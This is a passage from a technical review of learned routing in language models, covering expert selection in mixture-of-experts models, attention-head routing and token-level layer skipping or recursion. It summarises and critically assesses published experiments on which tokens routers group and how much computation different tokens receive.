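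Forcing tokens along a path shows what its experts can do, but the model may not depend on those experts when it chooses its own route. Athmaram and colleagues removed from one layer a religion expert that the router selects on its own, and this hurt predictions about religion no more than removing a comparable expert did. This fits the finding by Engmann and colleagues that many layers can lose most of their active experts without much harm. Removing the whole path might have a larger effect.

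Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, found stronger evidence by restoring an expert's contribution instead of removing it. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how strongly the model preferred "Virginia" to "Milan". They weakened this preference by adding noise to the embeddings of the road's name, then restored one expert's contribution to what it had been without the noise.

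In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 restored about half as much of the preference, on average, as the whole layer did. It restored more than other active experts, and using its contribution from a different fact didn't help. In Mixtral, the selected expert was less effective than the other active experts, but the two selected experts together were more effective than other pairs. So an expert can have a specific role in natural use, but in some models the role may belong to a set of experts.

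A change in one layer can also alter the routes in later layers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers. When they kept the later selections fixed, the average size of the change was still 91% to 93% of its size when those selections could vary. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on changes to later routes, although the difference could be larger in individual cases.

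### Tests in a cosine-routed model

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested experts in the small model from their "bank" comparison. Each expert has a single hidden unit, so it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the hidden state. The researchers labelled experts by the words this vector makes more likely, such as "before", "after" and "earlier" for a time expert. About 15% of the experts had a clear theme.

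The router compares a short vector for the token with one for each expert. Moving the token's vector towards a time expert's raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, including ones unrelated to time, such as "The recipe calls for". Blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking a place expert lowered that of place words by 23%. Rewriting a place expert's output vector lowered the probability of place words by 46% and had no effect on unrelated prompts.

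These effects are large, but they are weak evidence about which tokens the router groups together. The researchers chose the time expert because its output promotes time words, so using it more makes those words more likely, as expected. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts, even though the prompts were relevant to their labels. The labels describe what an expert does when it runs, and may not match the tokens the router sends to it.

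Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control. Each layer uses only about 1% of its experts for a token, so a random expert usually would not have run anyway. Blocking another active expert would be a fairer comparison.

A matching model with an ordinary router could be steered to a similar degree, so this kind of control doesn't require cosine routing. The advantage of cosine routing is that researchers can read the expert's position directly from the router. Both models are small and were trained only on Wikipedia articles, so experts in larger models may behave differently.

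### Do routers choose good routes?

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a different route could improve the output, beyond just changing it as in the experiments so far. They had four models solve mathematics problems and kept only the correct solutions. For each token, they compared the router's choice in one layer with 32 alternative routes that used the same number of experts. They made the alternatives by adding random noise to the logits of the highest-scoring experts, then measured the probability the model gave to the next token of the solution with each route.

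They grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's choice was the best | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
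| Up to 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

Changing the route makes almost no difference for most tokens, but for the hardest ones, the best alternative route raises the probability of the correct token by 20 percentage points. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router's choice is uninformative for these hardest tokens.

That conclusion is too strong, because picking the best of 32 routes after seeing the answer would produce a gap even if the router chose well. Suppose the alternatives give the correct token probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, and the router's choice gives it 0.45. The best alternative will average about 0.59, even though the router's choice is as good as a typical alternative.

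The rankings fit this explanation. On the hardest tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 routes less often than chance (3%), but it was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more than chance (30%). The alternatives are noisy versions of the router's choice, so some may do much better than it and others much worse.

A route that gives a higher probability to the token the model wrote isn't always better. If "So" and "Thus" would both continue a solution correctly, a route that favours one is no better than a route that favours the other. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the token was a lucky choice.

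They also give a reason why routers might miss better routes. Training corrects only the experts that ran, so the router never learns whether another set would have done better on that token. Load balancing can send tokens to neglected experts, but it doesn't account for how well those experts would handle a particular token.

### Retraining only the router

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Yoon and colleagues retrained only a model's last router to test whether it could learn to find better routes on new problems. It couldn't do this if better routes were only lucky draws. They used about 2,200 correct solutions for each of two models. Whenever a sampled route predicted a difficult token better than the current route, they trained the router to make the sampled route more likely.

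Success rates on new competition problems rose slightly for most numbers of attempts. Yoon and colleagues present this as evidence that the router can learn to choose some better routes, not as a practical way to improve a model. They don't compare this training with ordinary training on the same solutions, so the gain may not come from comparing routes.

Ordinary training of the routers had little effect in another experiment. In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) trained only OLMoE's routers, using about 220,000 examples. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 51.3% to 52.0%, a change no larger than the variation between runs.

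They then also gave the routers in the last seven layers data on how strongly the token attended to each of the previous 40 tokens, and accuracy rose to 55.4%. This suggests that the ordinary router's input limits what retraining can achieve, although the new routers also had more parameters. Giving the new routers attention patterns from unrelated texts would show how much of the gain comes from the information itself.

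When the new routers started at layer 9, tokens also attended more strongly to the first token of the text from layer 10 onwards, although the model's attention weights had not been retrained. Using the new routers in every layer lowered the average MMLU score by about two percentage points. Scores fell most in biology, history and philosophy, and rose slightly in mathematics. Kosmopoulou and colleagues suggest that changing early routes interferes with recalling facts.

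A retrained router may also work best with experts that have adapted to it. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports swapping the routers of two trained versions of a model. The better version's router improved the other version, but the largest gains came only when the router and experts had trained together.

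## Routers that choose attention heads or skip layers

Expert routers decide which networks process a token, but every token usually gets about the same amount of computation. Other routers choose among attention heads or decide how many layers process a token. Far less is known about which tokens these other routers group together, and some claims rest on a single example text.

### Choosing attention heads

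An attention stage usually has several parallel heads. Each head calculates its own attention weights, so one may draw mainly on the previous word and another on the subject of the sentence. In an ordinary transformer, every token uses all the heads. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) added a router that selects a few heads for each token.

The router scores, selects and weights attention heads the way an expert router does experts. Each head has its own matrices for calculating the token's query and for processing the result of attention. The query determines how strongly the token attends to each of the others. All heads share the matrices that calculate the other tokens' keys and values, which saves computation.

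The researchers examined a translation model that selects 16 of 32 heads for each token. They ranked the tokens for each head by

ratio = p(token, head) / (p(token) × p(head))

which is 1 if the choice of head doesn't depend on the token. These are some of the highest-ranked tokens for six heads:

| Researchers' label | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Location | Kaliningrad, Freiburg, Jesolo |
| Name | Marx, Donald, Socrates |
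| Technology | JPEG, DSLR, screen |
| Computer | Outlook, Excel, emails |
| Adverbs | likely, heavily, certainly |
| Reaction | supportive, misunderstanding, excitement |

All six heads are in the first layer of the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to see clear patterns in the other layers. The first layer's router runs before any attention, so it receives only the token's embedding and position. The lists therefore show that words with similar embeddings share heads, but can't show that the router distinguishes two senses of a word like "bank".

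The ratio also favours rare tokens. If the router selects a head for half of all tokens, the highest possible ratio is 2, and a token that occurs only once has a 50% chance of reaching that ratio. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such consistent themes, but requiring a minimum number of occurrences, as *OLMoE* does, would make the lists more reliable.

*MoH* (2024) describes a later design in which each token also selects its heads. In *Mixture of Sparse Attention* (2025), each head selects its tokens instead. Some tokens can then get more heads than others, so the routing determines both the kind and the amount of computation each token receives.

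### Passing through a layer or around it

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, trained models in which a token can skip a whole layer. The router has a single row w, so it gives each token x one score:

r = w · x

The layer processes the k tokens in the text with the highest scores and leaves the others unchanged:

output = x + r f(x) for selected tokens, and x for the rest

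Here f is the layer's attention stage and feed-forward network. The best models processed only 256 of every 2,048 tokens (12.5%) in every other layer, and all tokens in the other layers. Models that chose the tokens at random did much worse.

Here, the router ranks tokens against each other and sends the top k through the layer, rather than ranking experts for each token as in an expert layer. Suppose the words of "The river bank flooded" score 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and k is 2. The layer processes "river" and "bank". If "flooded" had scored 0.7, "bank" would have skipped the layer, even though its own hidden state would be the same.

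A model can't use this rule while generating text, because later tokens don't have scores yet. One solution is to add a training penalty that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a fixed threshold and the others below it. Another is to use a small network that predicts whether a token would be selected. Interpreting the routes requires knowing which rule produced them.

Raposo and colleagues observed that some tokens went through every layer, while others skipped layers whenever possible. Their preliminary analysis suggests that tokens go through more layers when the next token is harder to predict. The paper doesn't report how strong this relationship is or which types of token go through more layers.

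### Choosing the number of passes

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, used a router to decide how many times the same group of layers processes a token. They tried two versions, here with up to three passes:

- A router scores the tokens before each pass. The first pass takes all tokens, the second takes the top two thirds, and the third takes half of those. A token that drops out can't return.
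- A router reads each token's hidden state once, at the start, and assigns it one, two or three passes.

With equal training computation, the first version averaged 42.6% on a set of benchmarks and the second 40.0%.

The evidence about token types comes from one example text. "People", "Drugs" and the pieces of a phrase ending in "confident" got three passes, "and" and the line break got two, and words of moderate importance typically got one. Bae and colleagues conclude that the number of passes closely follows a token's semantic importance, but "and" got more passes than words they consider more important. "People" may also have got three passes because it was the first word. The quotas also affect the number of passes, because a third of the tokens must get three passes in training even if the whole text is easy.

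*T-LoopFormer* (2026) describes a model whose router also sets each token's number of passes, based on the token's initial hidden state. Tokens got 3.69 passes on average, and a few got many more. These results show only that the router assigned different numbers of passes to different tokens, although the paper takes them as confirmation that different tokens need different numbers.

### Which types of token get more computation

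The best evidence on token types comes from Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*. They added a gate to every attention stage and feed-forward network of trained Llama models, then trained the models further. Each gate multiplies its stage's output by values between 0 and 1, and a penalty keeps those values low. When the model runs, each stage skips the tokens with the lowest average gate values.

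Over a whole evaluation run, numbers had higher gate values than prepositions, verbs and nouns in attention layers 6 to 9. Prepositions had the lowest values of these types throughout the attention layers. In the feed-forward networks, values were high for all types. The marker that opens every text had the highest average value of any token across three test sets. The claim that punctuation also gets high values comes from one sample text, a short word problem.

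These differences are small in absolute terms (in one attention layer, most values fell near 0.685, 0.692 or 0.702), but they matter because the method skips tokens by rank.

Other studies found that spaces and punctuation get less computation. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) reports this for small models that read one character at a time, but shows only one passage of Shakespeare and leaves counts by token type to future work. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measured the average number of passes per token, without a learned stopping rule. On educational web text, the average was 3.58 for spaces, 3.81 for numerals, 4.16 for punctuation and 4.25 for words. On simple children's stories, numerals got the most passes. The study attributes this change to the text, but the two experiments also differed in scale.

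*VersatileFFN* (2025) presents a word cloud from a model that chooses how many passes each token gets in each layer. "Clean", "remove", "cut" and "cup" got more passes, while "make", "use", "water" and "will" got fewer. The paper describes this as a contrast between specific action words and common, generic ones. However, the word cloud covers only the first layer, and the model used most of its extra passes in layers 11 to 14.

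### Why the amount can group tokens differently from the kind

Expert routers can separate tokens that need different processing, even if they need the same amount of it. A router that only decides whether to skip a layer gives each token one score, so it will treat words for injuries and words for electronic components alike if they are equally worth processing.

How much processing a token needs also depends on how hard the next token is to predict, because the model makes that prediction from the current token's final hidden state. The word "day" is easy to predict after "at the end of the", but many words could follow "she opened the". A router that responded to this difficulty would send the last "the" in each phrase through a different number of layers, although the two have the same spelling, part of speech and meaning.

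*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) supports this explanation with evidence from the provisional predictions at each layer of two ordinary models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. When the predicted word was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20.

But difficulty doesn't explain everything. In the character-level models, spaces got less computation than letters in the middle of words, although at a space the model has to predict the first letter of the next word, which is usually harder to predict than a later one. The study's claim that its router responds to difficulty seems to be based on how predictable the current character was, not the next one.

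A token can also be worth processing because later tokens may use it. Raposo and colleagues point out that if a token skips a layer, later tokens can't attend to it there. This could explain why the opening marker got such high gate values in the Llama experiment, since every later token can attend to it. It could also explain why spaces got less computation in the character-level models. Those models skipped only the feed-forward network, so later characters could still attend to the skipped ones.

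Even if a router did give more computation to the tokens whose next prediction would benefit most, its choices would depend on how its developers measured that benefit. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compared prediction error before and after six passes. The error fell by 67% for punctuation and other single-byte tokens, and by 42% for rare tokens. But rare tokens started with a much larger error, so their absolute improvement was greater (3.39 against 1.92 nats, a unit of prediction error). A router would therefore favour punctuation if it were designed to maximise proportional improvement, but rare tokens if it were designed to maximise absolute improvement.

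The token to be predicted can also distort comparisons between subjects. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed the early or late layers of ordinary models and measured how well they predicted a token three positions ahead. Mathematics seemed to depend more on early layers than Wikipedia text did. But in the three models they analysed in detail, the effect came entirely from spaces, which were 8% to 10% of the tokens to be predicted in mathematics and under 3% in Wikipedia. When they excluded spaces, the effect reversed. A claim that a router uses more layers for mathematics would need the same check.

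### When GPT-2 needs its feed-forward network

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested more directly whether the need for computation depends on the token or its context. The main experiments used GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary model with 24 layers. For each layer tested, Balogh fitted a single matrix that imitates the feed-forward network without its nonlinear function. The cost of using this cheaper substitute for a token is

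δ = prediction error with the substitute − prediction error with the full network

A simple classifier, called the gate, then learned to predict from the hidden state whether δ was in the lower half, where the substitute is good enough. With the best gate at each layer, the model used the substitute for about 40% of tokens on average.

To find out what the gates relied on, Balogh split the hidden state into the token's embedding and everything else, which he treated as context, and trained a gate on each part. Each gate's score is the chance that it correctly ranks a random token that needs the full network against one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.500.

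| Layer | Full hidden state | Context only | Token embedding only | "Token type" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.568 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.567 | 0.607 |

Balogh concludes that context carries virtually all the useful information and that token identity adds nothing, but context has a clear advantage only in layer 23, the last layer. The scores in the other two layers are nearly equal. The embedding predicts poorly, but so does everything else. The "token type" gate in the last column did as well as the context gate, which is also a problem for the conclusion. The description of the method mentions only three gates, so it's unclear what this one received. If it received categories such as function word or number, these predict the need for the full network about as well as context does.

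The context part may also contain information about the token, because earlier layers can add such information to the hidden state and subtracting the embedding can leave a trace of the embedding. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 0) and the embedding is (0, 1), the remainder is (3, −1), whose second entry comes entirely from the embedding. Balogh found that the two parts point in somewhat opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35, and suggested that context overwrites the token's identity. But at layer 23, given the reported vector lengths, the subtraction alone would produce a similarity of about −0.32 even if the hidden state were unrelated to the embedding.

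Two further tests don't depend on this split. In one, thirteen features of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and the uncertainty of the next prediction, together explained at most 1.3% of the variance in δ in the three layers. This is also evidence against difficulty as the main explanation, at least for this kind of substitution. However, a few very large values of δ probably account for much of the variance, and these would be hard to predict from any feature.

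Balogh also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full network in layer 12, based on at least ten occurrences of each. Of these, 149 also occurred in a sample of other Wikipedia articles, where only 47 still met the threshold and 40 did better with the substitute than with the full network. The correlation between the two samples in how much worse each token did with the substitute was 0.04, and in fiction it was −0.06. By contrast, Roller and colleagues found that a fixed table of token IDs chose experts about as well as a learned router.

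Some of this failure is expected, because tokens chosen for their high average cost over as few as ten occurrences will include many whose average was high only by chance. Comparing two random halves of the same articles would show how much of the failure is due to noise and how much to a change of context.

The gates' scores correlated with whether a token was a function word (0.18 to 0.62, depending on the layer), but the token's actual need for the computation hardly did (0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23). A gate can therefore group tokens by grammar even if grammar barely predicts which tokens need the computation. Ternovtsii and Bilak found a more robust grammatical grouping in their expert model, where 30% to 40% of the experts in each layer favoured function words and the separation held among words of similar frequency.

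GPT-2's gates also differ from the other routers in this section because Balogh fitted them to a model that was already trained. Training a model together with its gates may make it easier to predict how much computation a token needs. Cutting computation by 30% lowered accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 45.6% to 26.7% when Laitenberger and colleagues trained gates on a frozen model, but only from 44.3% to 32.7% when they trained the model and gates together. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that the model learns to store cues in its hidden states about which tokens to skip, although it may also learn to cope better with skipped layers.
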